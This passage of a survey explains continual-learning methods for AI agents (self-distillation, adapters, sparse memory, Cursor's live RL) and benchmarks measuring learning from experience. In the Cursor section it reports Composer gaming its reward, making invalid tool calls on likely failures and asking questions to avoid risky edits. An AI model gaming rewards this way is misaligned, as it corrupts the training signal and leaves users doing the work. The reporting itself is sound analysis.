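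The method uses two copies of the model. The student sees only the task and writes an answer. The teacher sees the same task together with an expert's answer. It reads what the student wrote and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\bigr)$$

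Here $x$ is the task, $c$ is the expert's answer and $\theta$ are the student's weights. The researchers got better results with the divergence taken in the other direction. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves too. Training became unstable when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, and the student learned less when the teacher kept the original weights.

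Suppose the student begins to enter a gross weight of 500 kg for Supplier X. The teacher, which has the clerk's corrected declaration in its context, gives 540 a much higher probability at that point. The two models' predictions match on nearly everything else on the form, so training changes little else.

Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. It made the right tool call in 42% of cases without an example and in every case with one. The teacher's outputs differed from the original model's about half as much as a model's outputs did after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on three new tasks and the average score on six tests of old abilities. That average was 65.5% before training.

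| New task | Before training | Supervised: new task | Supervised: old abilities | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

A single model learning the three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but quickly lost them when trained with supervised fine-tuning.

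The table probably exaggerates the difference in forgetting, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave each method its best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues criticised this practice. When they used more careful settings, supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions caused slightly less forgetting than self-distillation. Self-distillation's advantage on the new task looks more reliable, because it appeared in both studies.

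The teacher has to be good at learning from its context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. Self-distillation also needed about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", even though it had been given no text. The method also had trouble with larger changes in behaviour, such as getting a model that answers directly to reason at length before answering.

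*iSDFT* (2026) criticises the method for treating the teacher as the full target at every token, which favours learning over stability as much as possible. An importer might prefer to move the student only part of the way toward the teacher, particularly if the clerk is sometimes wrong.

### Learning from the user's next message

Users seldom supply a model answer, but their next message often shows what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use that message in place of the expert's example. For each token $i$ of the original answer, they compare two probabilities from the same model, $p_i$ without the user's later message in its context and $q_i$ with it:

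$$A_i=\log q_i-\log p_i$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the customs agent gave "500" a probability of 90%, and the clerk replied, "That's the net weight." If the probability of "500" falls to 5% when the reply is added to the context, its score is $\log(0.05/0.90)\approx-2.9$. The following "kg" is as likely as before, so it scores about zero. The comparison therefore helps with credit assignment by singling out the wrong token.

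The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations. Most of the gains were small. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and lost nothing on the other tests. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a general helpfulness test but lost 1.2 points on hard problems, mainly in mathematics and coding. The training was off-policy because older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations. A firm that trained on its own agent's answers might do better.

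*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's computer. After each step, a judge model uses what happened next, such as a user's reply or a tool's output, to rate the step several times as +1, 0 or −1. The majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply explains what should change, the judge condenses it into a short hint, and a copy of the agent's model with the hint in its context acts as the teacher. Rewards are available after nearly every step, while hints are rarer but more informative, so the system trains on both. It updates the weights after every 16 examples while the agent keeps working.

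Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users: a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions it took until the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row. When one 4-billion-parameter model was trained on all three users, it needed 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.5 for the memory system Mem0. When each user had a separate model, training took 15.0 sessions and Mem0 took 15.1, so training had almost no advantage over stored notes for a single user. The preferences were also easy to write down, since the teaching assistant only required at least 100 tokens. Preferences that users couldn't state would be a harder test.

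### Adapters and training during use

Many systems for training during use change only an adapter. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The adapter is quick to save, replace or remove, but it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, as the previous section described.

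*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains such an adapter behind the interface an agent already uses to call its model. A customs agent can file each declaration only once, so it can't learn by comparing the results of eight attempts at the same one, as some popular reinforcement learning methods require. The system therefore keeps each attempt in a buffer and reuses it for several updates. One chip trains the adapter while another runs the agent, which switches to the new adapter without stopping.

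Reusing old attempts helps only up to a limit, because they come from earlier versions of the model. With one reinforcement learning method, results improved when attempts stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that. With self-distillation, attempts could stay in the buffer for 50 updates without making training unstable.

In the test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent had to follow complicated rules while an attacker model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. There were 100 scenarios in five groups, and the researchers tested the agent on all five groups each time it finished one.

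Without learning, the agent followed the rules in 27.2% of cases. On groups it had not yet trained on, it averaged 28.3% with past examples in its context, about 37% with two standard reinforcement learning methods, and 61.2% with self-distillation. After all five groups, the agent scored 75.2% overall with self-distillation and 24.1% with past examples, slightly worse than with no learning. Its scores on earlier groups also fell less with self-distillation, by 4.2 points compared with 8.9.

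This is unusually direct evidence for learning in weights, but it comes from one narrow task and a small model that made poor use of examples. The loss on earlier groups measures forgetting within that task and wouldn't show whether the agent got worse at arithmetic. The system also relied on a program that checked every answer against the rules.

### Changing a few memory slots

An adapter affects everything the model does. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) instead confines each update to a small part of the network. It uses a model in which a table of memory slots replaces one of the feed-forward layers. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trainable weights. The table has a million slots, and the model uses only 32 of them per token in each of four parallel lookups.

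Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore borrows a formula that search engines use to find the words most typical of a document. It gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the new training batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those use it. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary batches. Suppose the notes on Supplier X cause 10,000 lookups. A slot that accounts for 200 of them but also appears in every ordinary batch scores zero, since $\log(1001/1001)=0$. Another accounts for only 50 but appears in just nine ordinary batches, and it scores $0.005\times\log(1001/10)\approx0.023$. Training then changes only the values in the highest-scoring slots.

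Lin and colleagues taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating 500 memory slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The memory method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) accounts for some of the difference in forgetting. The researchers gave each method the optimiser that suited it best, but LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less, and also learned less, with a simpler one.

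Lin and colleagues tested only the learning of facts, and acknowledge that looking facts up is the natural solution today. They hope the same approach will work for skills such as coding, where it is harder to know what to look up. The developer also has to build the memory table into the model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models, and reports fast learning with little forgetting.

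Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2025, also separates lasting knowledge from recent lessons, but it does so by updating some parts of the network often and others seldom. That way, new experience doesn't immediately overwrite what the slower parts have stored.

### Training data that the model writes

Training a model on documents in their original form is a poor way to teach it their contents. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to predict the text of Wikipedia articles about disasters in 2025, and it answered only 9% of questions about them fully correctly. Supervised training on questions and answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation to 89%. This suggests that the importer would gain little from training on raw logs until a person or a model had turned them into exercises.

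*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. For a passage on Supplier X, the list might include "If Supplier X's packing list gives 500 kg, the shipment weighs more than 500 kg with its packaging." The model trains a LoRA adapter on the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop rewards the model for writing material that led to good answers, so it gradually learns to write text that is more useful for its own training.

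Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when the training data also included implications written by the model itself, and to 46.3% when the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote them. After two rounds of SEAL, which trains the model to write better material, Qwen2.5-7B reached 47.0% with its own material. When it was trained on 200 passages together, accuracy was 43.8% with SEAL and 39.4% with material from GPT-4.1.

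SEAL doesn't solve forgetting. As the model made more updates, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. The outer loop is also slow, because the researchers have to train and test a model to score each piece of writing, and this takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five attempts at each would take four to six hours if run one at a time. Each passage also needs questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle rewrite its tools or its whole update procedure, whereas SEAL lets it choose only training data and a few settings.

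### Cursor's live training

The best-documented commercial example is Cursor's training of its coding model, Composer, described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Cursor trains Composer partly on sessions with real users because, it says, programmers are harder to simulate than computers. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before release. A cycle takes only about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained.

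In a comparison between groups of users, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measures depend on user reactions much like those that Cursor trains on, so they would miss faults that users overlook.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A customs agent could similarly learn to ask the clerk for every weight, which would bring its error rate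 close to zero but leave the clerk doing the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain, because they complain when the work doesn't get done. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but the clerk would be less likely to notice a wrong gross weight on a container that nobody weighs.

Live use is only one source of Composer's ability. The model is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, and found more reward hacking in that training. The small gains from live training therefore can't explain most of the difference between major versions.

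### Weights for a single customer

Composer learns from all its users at once. As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have released a model that keeps updating its weights from one customer's use. In January, the publication Transformer described the weights of frontier models as frozen once the models are in use. The reason it gave for keeping them frozen was that if a shared model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also found no frontier model that learns by updating its weights after release.

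Smaller companies come closer, usually with open-weight models. The startup Trajectory logs cases where Decagon's customer-support agent falls short, such as when a return request ends up with a human. According to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, Trajectory uses these cases to train a new model as often as weekly. The company says its models beat those of the frontier laboratories on a customer's most important narrow tasks. Cursor is exploring models for particular organisations but has not announced one.

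One obstacle is a lack of data. Cursor needs large batches because its users' reactions are a noisy signal, so it collects billions of tokens in each cycle. At the rate estimated earlier, 300 million tokens every six months, the importer's agent would take more than three years to produce two billion. The importer would therefore have to pool its data with other firms or use methods that learn more from each example, such as self-distillation.

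Memory is another. At one byte per number, a trillion-parameter model takes about a terabyte, or the memory of thirteen H100 chips. For 1,000 customers, the main choices compare roughly as follows, assuming adapters 1% the size of the model:

| Arrangement | Weights to store | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all | 1 TB | Every customer's data improves the same model | Local habits may conflict, and customers may refuse to share data |
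| One adapter per customer | 11 TB | Lessons stay separate, and an update is small | Each adapter needs its own tests, and retraining when the base model changes |
| One fully retrained model per customer | 1,000 TB | Training can change anything in the model | A separate copy to train, test and run for each customer |

An adapter saves most of this only if many customers can share one running copy of the base model. Baseten currently merges each adapter into the model at deployment, so a customer with its own adapter still needs a complete copy in memory. The company plans to run one copy and select an adapter for each request. Frequent updates also make models slower to run. Many systems save time by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them, but the predictions get worse as the large model changes.

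Even a small model can be expensive for one customer. The CLaaS experiment used two H100s for one agent. If the importer rented both around the clock to handle twenty declarations a day, the GPUs would be idle most of the time. A weekly training run would cost much less, but the clerk might correct the same supplier's weight several times before the model learned it. The importer could keep the correction in a note until the updated model passed its tests, then delete the note.

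Some companies still find retraining worthwhile. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters first tried fairly simple LoRA training, which improved the intended tasks but damaged other abilities. The company now continues the original training of an open-weight model on its own data, followed by several further stages. An importer could not justify such a large project for its packing lists.

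### What weights can hold that notes cannot

Storing plain facts in the weights has shown little advantage in accuracy over looking them up. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on the 2025 disasters, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly from its weights after self-distillation. The original model scored 91% when the harness always gave it the right article. Real searches sometimes return the wrong article, which would favour weights. But a note is quicker to write and far easier to correct than a weight update, so the lesson about Supplier X belongs in a note.

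The case for updating the weights is stronger when a task depends on many connected details. The software company C3 AI has its own system for describing data, which doesn't appear in public training text. Lorica reports that models passed only 11% of its coding tests when they could retrieve the documentation. Frontier models running as agents with tools reached about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. A model that had learned the system thoroughly might answer without working it out each time. The same would apply to a customs agent that had to combine hundreds of exceptions on every form.

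Weights might also hold tacit skills, such as the clerk's sense of which discrepancies matter, because a model could learn a pattern from a thousand decisions without anyone stating a rule. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in weights could also let a model form new abstractions, not only recombine those it has. Such abstractions are close to what Byrnes thinks longer contexts can't provide, but the idea that learning in weights would produce them remains a conjecture.

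Few experiments directly compare updating weights with keeping experience in notes or context, and their results disagree. AI Engineer notes that the first version of *Continual Learning Bench* tested conversation histories, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that changes weights. CLaaS found that updating weights worked much better, *OpenClaw-RL* found that the two approaches tied for individual users, and Mirtaheri and colleagues found that replaying past attempts in the context helped more than either of their two training methods. All three used small models, which may be worse than frontier models at using notes and cheaper to retrain. The strongest argument for updating weights is that it could teach judgement an expert can't explain, but this argument has the least evidence because none of the three tested it.

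## Do agents improve with experience? What the benchmarks measure

A high score may come from a strong model rather than from learning, and even a rising score is weak evidence that the agent has learned. If an importer's agent gets more customs declarations right in November than in June, the November shipments may have been easier.

In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) argues that a sequence of tasks tests learning only if the tasks share hidden structure, the agent gets feedback from which it can discover that structure, and there is room for improvement that better training before release couldn't supply. Asawa gives the example of problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. An agent could work through a hundred of them in order, but they would still test ability rather than learning, because nobody designed one problem to help with the next.

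### The gain metric

*Continual Learning Bench*, which Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, runs each agent twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run, the agent keeps its history or notes from one task to the next. In the stateless run, it starts afresh each time. The gain on task $t$ is the difference between the two rewards:

$$g_t=r_t^{\text{stateful}}-r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

A hard task lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Domains also use different scales, such as forecasting error or poker winnings. To average across them, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room the agent had for improvement:

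$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

The bars stand for averages over all the tasks in a domain, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average reward possible.

Suppose two importers score their agents' declarations from 0 to 1. The first agent averages 0.90 with its memory and 0.88 without it, while the second averages 0.70 and 0.40. The first is better at the job, but the second has learned more, with a gain of 0.30 compared with 0.02. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible gives normalised gains of 17% (0.02/0.12) and 50% (0.30/0.60). When an agent already scores close to the maximum without memory, a small change in that score can change the normalised gain a lot. If the first agent had scored 0.89 without memory, its normalised gain would have been only 9%.

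### Six domains with something to discover

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains. Two or three specialists in each domain checked that the tasks were realistic and that earlier tasks would help with later ones.

| Domain | Tasks | What the agent can discover and reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including any that are silent in the current scan |
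| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests |
| Epidemiology | 20 datasets from five studies | Which traits predict survival, although each study names and codes them differently |
| Database queries | 40 questions | How the tables are laid out and what the values mean |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows for different products and cities |

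In the database domain, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews without a description of the database. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. One question is how many electronics reviews come from verified purchases. An agent that already knows the answer is in the column "vrf" of the table "g2_reviews" needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent starting from scratch needs two or three queries to find this out, so it scores at most 0.87.

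After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so a query that uses it still runs and returns an outdated figure without an error message. Other changes are easier to notice, such as a renamed table or some missing dates. The agent has to work out which of its lessons still hold, as the customs agent would if Supplier X corrected its template.

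Models often failed at this kind of revision. They held on to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Still, experience helped in this domain. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best combination, averaged 0.55 with its history and 0.21 without it, a normalised gain of 43.6%. When Sonnet 4.6 simply kept its full history, much of its gain on the database came from avoiding the complete failures that were common in its stateless run, so a gain like this doesn't have to come from steady improvement.

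### Full history compared with memory systems

The researchers tested twelve combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. They ran each five times, except Codex, which they ran once. The simplest method keeps the whole history in the context window. In others, the agent keeps a notepad, Mem0 extracts and retrieves memories, or ACE maintains its playbook.

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average normalised gain, at 25.4%, or about a quarter of the improvement available to it. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run compared with $30.40 for Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash with full history gained 16.4% for $7.60.

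The averages hide large differences between domains. The table gives normalised gains for five of the combinations, calculated from the published totals.

| Domain | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Software repair | 23% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Epidemiology | 7% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
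| Database queries | 25% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |

Nearly half of the leader's average comes from sales forecasting, the shortest sequence. The average over the other five domains is about 16%. In sales forecasting, the agent saw only one store's sales for the past year at a time, but it could save the data before the next year's figures replaced them. A stateful agent therefore had more data as well as more experience.

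A memory method that helps in one domain can hurt in another. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting. But in poker, it won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it kept notes, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh.

The results of *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that dedicated memory systems didn't reliably improve on keeping the full history in context. The paper concludes that full history works better, which is too strong for Mem0. With the same model and at the same cost, Mem0 matched full history on gain, although it earned less reward overall. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, which averages the results slightly differently, Mem0 was ahead on gain in late November 2026, at 22.4% against 18.9%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full history, though within the margin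 of error.

Small differences in the ranking mean little, because each stateless baseline was run only once. The error margins for total gain in each domain are the same as those for reward, so they don't account for random variation in the baseline.

The sequences may also favour full history because, as Asawa acknowledges, they may be too short to show its limits. Six months of customs work wouldn't fit in any current context window, so the importer couldn't use full history even though it ranked first.

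### Separating stability from plasticity

Each domain has several phases, such as the database before and after its change, or a run of hands against one type of opponent. The researchers used the boundaries between phases to split the normalised gain into two parts. The stability part comes from the first task of each phase, when the agent has only its older experience to go on:

$$\hat g_{\text{stab}}=f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r_B^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

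Here $B$ is the set of those first tasks and $f_B$ is their share of all tasks. The plasticity part uses the same formula for the remaining tasks, and the two parts add up to $\hat g$. In the database domain, the first question after the change counts towards stability and the next 19 count towards plasticity.

This is a narrower meaning of stability than usual. The benchmark measures whether old lessons help in a new situation, but it mostly doesn't test whether the agent can still handle the old one. Poker is an exception, because two of the opponents return later. The stability part also has far fewer tasks than the plasticity part.

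Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code had the most plastic learning. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE showed almost no stability. Their gains came from repeated practice within a phase and partly disappeared when the situation changed.

In a sales forecasting task, an agent scored 0.945 and concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a particular bed in New York. It changed its forecast to about 228 a year with no growth. When its next score was 0.936, it decided it had gone too low and forecast 321, rising to 580 within four years. The researchers call this a failure of stability because the agent let the latest result override its earlier beliefs about long-term demand. But credit assignment was also part of the problem, because the agent received only a single score for 75 forecasts and couldn't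 tell from it whether the bed forecast was to blame.

The second agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. Its notepad contained relevant evidence from earlier studies, but it decided that 28 of the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimates. It scored 0.005 out of an average maximum of 0.162. The agent had to recognise that the evidence applied, so a better search of the notes wouldn't have been enough.

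### Results with newer models

The leaderboard still listed only the original twelve combinations in late November, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, published that month, tested some newer models on a different kind of work. Agents had 30 minutes per task to build the best predictive model or formula they could for a dataset. The tasks came in sequences of three to five related ones, and the researchers compared agents that kept their session and files between tasks with agents that started afresh each time.

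They measured speed as well as final quality. If $r_j$ is the quality of the solution the agent submits at time $t_j$, and $B$ is the time limit, then the agent's search score is

$$U=\frac1B\int_0^B\max_{j:\,t_j\le t} r_j\,dt$$

The search score is the quality of the best solution so far, averaged over the available time. Suppose two agents each have 30 minutes. One submits a solution worth 80 points after 6 minutes, and the other submits an equally good one after 18. If neither improves on it, their search scores are 64 and 32, although their final results are the same.

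| Model | Final score when starting afresh | Change in final score with experience | Change in search score with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience made all five models faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. Agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end.

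The advantage came from the agents' first solutions. With experience, Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 8.6 minutes sooner. No model had any advantage left after the researchers adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution. The agents had learned to start well, perhaps by reusing code, but showed no sign of having become better at improving a solution.

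The two strongest models had the least room to improve, which could explain a small gain but not a slight decline. Most comparisons use a single pair of runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which was run three times, the change in search score varied by up to 7.1 points between runs, more than its average gain.

To test whether a lesson's content mattered, the researchers also ran agents that started each task afresh. They gave these agents short "insight cards" from earlier work in the same sequence, cards from an unrelated sequence, or no cards. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solutions of Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.6 to 5.9 points but lowered their search scores. Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card had similar effects on the final result, so part of the effect may come from general working habits that help whether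 or not the card is relevant. Very specific cards could also do harm, and some led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of predictive model.

Faster work of the same final quality could still be useful to an importer. An agent that knows where each supplier lists weights would finish sooner, even if a new agent would eventually fill in the same figures.

### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, comes closer to ordinary office work but can't isolate learning. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, is a "ladder" of five assignments. In one ladder, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes that version lacks. It then measures the effects of one bug, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. Later assignments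 draw on earlier findings, files and procedures.

An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and any levels it doesn't reach count as failed. To pass, it has to meet every item on a checklist written by a specialist. The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and a harness. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the harness's memory carried over from one ladder to the next. They ran the whole exam twice, first with one submission per level. In the second run, an agent that failed a level was told which broad part of the checklist it had failed and could submit once more.

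Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. In the second run, it completed 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). Across all combinations, feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%.

The exam has no control run in which the agent lacks memory. Its creators say that to measure what retained knowledge contributes, they would need to repeat the exam with the harness reset before every ladder. The 5.3 points don't isolate that contribution, because they combine the effect of the feedback with that of a second try. An agent that remembered nothing from earlier ladders could also correct a form once told which section was wrong.

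The falling pass rates at later levels also cannot show whether agents learn. With two submissions, the median combination passed 62.5% of first levels but only 8.3% of fifth levels. Part of the drop comes from the benchmark's design, because an agent that fails an early level fails all the later ones too. The checklists also grow from about 19 items to 37. If an agent met each item 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 68% of the short checklists and 47% of the long ones with no change in its ability.

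Among ladders where an agent had passed the previous level, the median pass rate rose from 55.2% at the second level to 80.0% at the fifth. Selection could explain this rise without any learning, because only the ladders that suited the agent best remained by the fifth level. In the second run, the median combination had 14 ladders left to attempt at that level.

The scores are still useful for judging how well complete systems handle long chains of related work. The choice of harness, for example, made a large difference. With the same six models and two submissions, the Hermes-Agent harness passed 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Better memory may explain Hermes-Agent's lead, but it also used 1.9 times as many tokens, and the exam can't separate the two explanations. Newer models didn't always score higher, as Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

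Researchers could run a proper control with the exam's existing tasks, because they can start an agent at any level and supply the files it would have produced at earlier levels. They could give the same third-level files to an agent that had done the first two levels and to one that hadn't. Any consistent difference in their results would come from what the first agent had learned beyond what was in the files.

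### Whether the tasks are related

Comparison with a control without memory is still misleading if the test sequence contains nothing worth remembering. If the importer tested its agent on 50 shipments from 50 suppliers, none with unusual habits, every memory system would show a gain of about zero, and the importer couldn't tell a good system from a bad one.

*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and reasoning. Controlled sequences were built so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. "Naive" sequences didn't guarantee this. The naive sequences hardly distinguished between memory designs, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn.

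Memory often brought little gain, and sometimes made results worse, on naive sequences or separate tasks the agents hadn't seen. An importer needs both kinds of test. Controlled tests show whether a memory system can learn when there is something to learn, but they probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work, where many shipments have nothing in common.

An earlier benchmark, *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), also arranged tasks around shared skills. It tested agents on databases, operating systems and collections of linked facts, and found that replaying past experience in the context gave limited help because much of it was irrelevant and it took up too much of the context window. *Continual Learning Bench* later found that keeping the full history in the context was among the best methods. Newer models with longer context windows may explain the difference, but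 the two benchmarks also use different tasks.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) controls the relationship between tasks more tightly. Its agents practise two related basic tasks in simulated physical environments, then attempt an advanced one. Their results are compared with attempts made without practice. *ContinualSkillBench* uses longer sequences of 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through the subtasks in order generally helped, but the gains varied widely between models and domains.

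### Where the results conflict

Researchers disagree most about whether organised memory is worth having. Like *Continual Learning Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that showing an agent all its old logs usually worked better than ACE. But *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found a clear benefit from organising what an agent has learned. Its agent repaired code over 12 rounds in which several families of task recurred. The harness tested each new skill before saving it, and for each task retrieved only skills from the same family.

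Over 27 sequences in random order, this agent scored 0.055 higher on average than one that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than one that used a single memory for everything. Using a single memory was thus slightly worse than not learning. This fits what Hu and colleagues saw when advice from one kind of task crowded out advice from another.

These results may be compatible, because a model that sees its whole history can ignore what doesn't apply, while a harness may retrieve the wrong items. None of the benchmarks has tested this by comparing both methods on the same work as the history grows from tens of tasks to thousands.

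It is also unclear whether stronger models gain more from experience. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6 (19.5% compared with 25.4%) with the same full-history method, and Opus 5 gained nothing in final quality on the data tasks. Anthropic's result for Slay the Spire suggested that stronger models gain more, but the comparisons cover different tasks.

### Months of work and changing weights

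The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* is 120 hands of poker, whereas a new employee does thousands of tasks in six months. The *Continual Learning Exam* has 600 levels, but its best agent passed fewer than half and never saw many of the others. These tests are too short to show whether an agent's notes would slowly get worse over hundreds of revisions, as they did in the puzzle experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues.

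Repeated rounds of improvement also need testing. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) criticise the usual way of evaluating automatic methods for tuning agents, which is to tune an agent once against a fixed benchmark and report the gain as if it were a stable property of the method. An importer that tuned its agent every month would want to know whether the third round kept the gains of the first two.

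None of the main benchmarks has yet reported results for agents that update their weights, though Asawa says his group plans to add such methods, along with longer task sequences. A fair test of weight-updating methods would also need to check abilities outside the sequence, because the gain metric counts only rewards on tasks within it and would miss any forgetting elsewhere.

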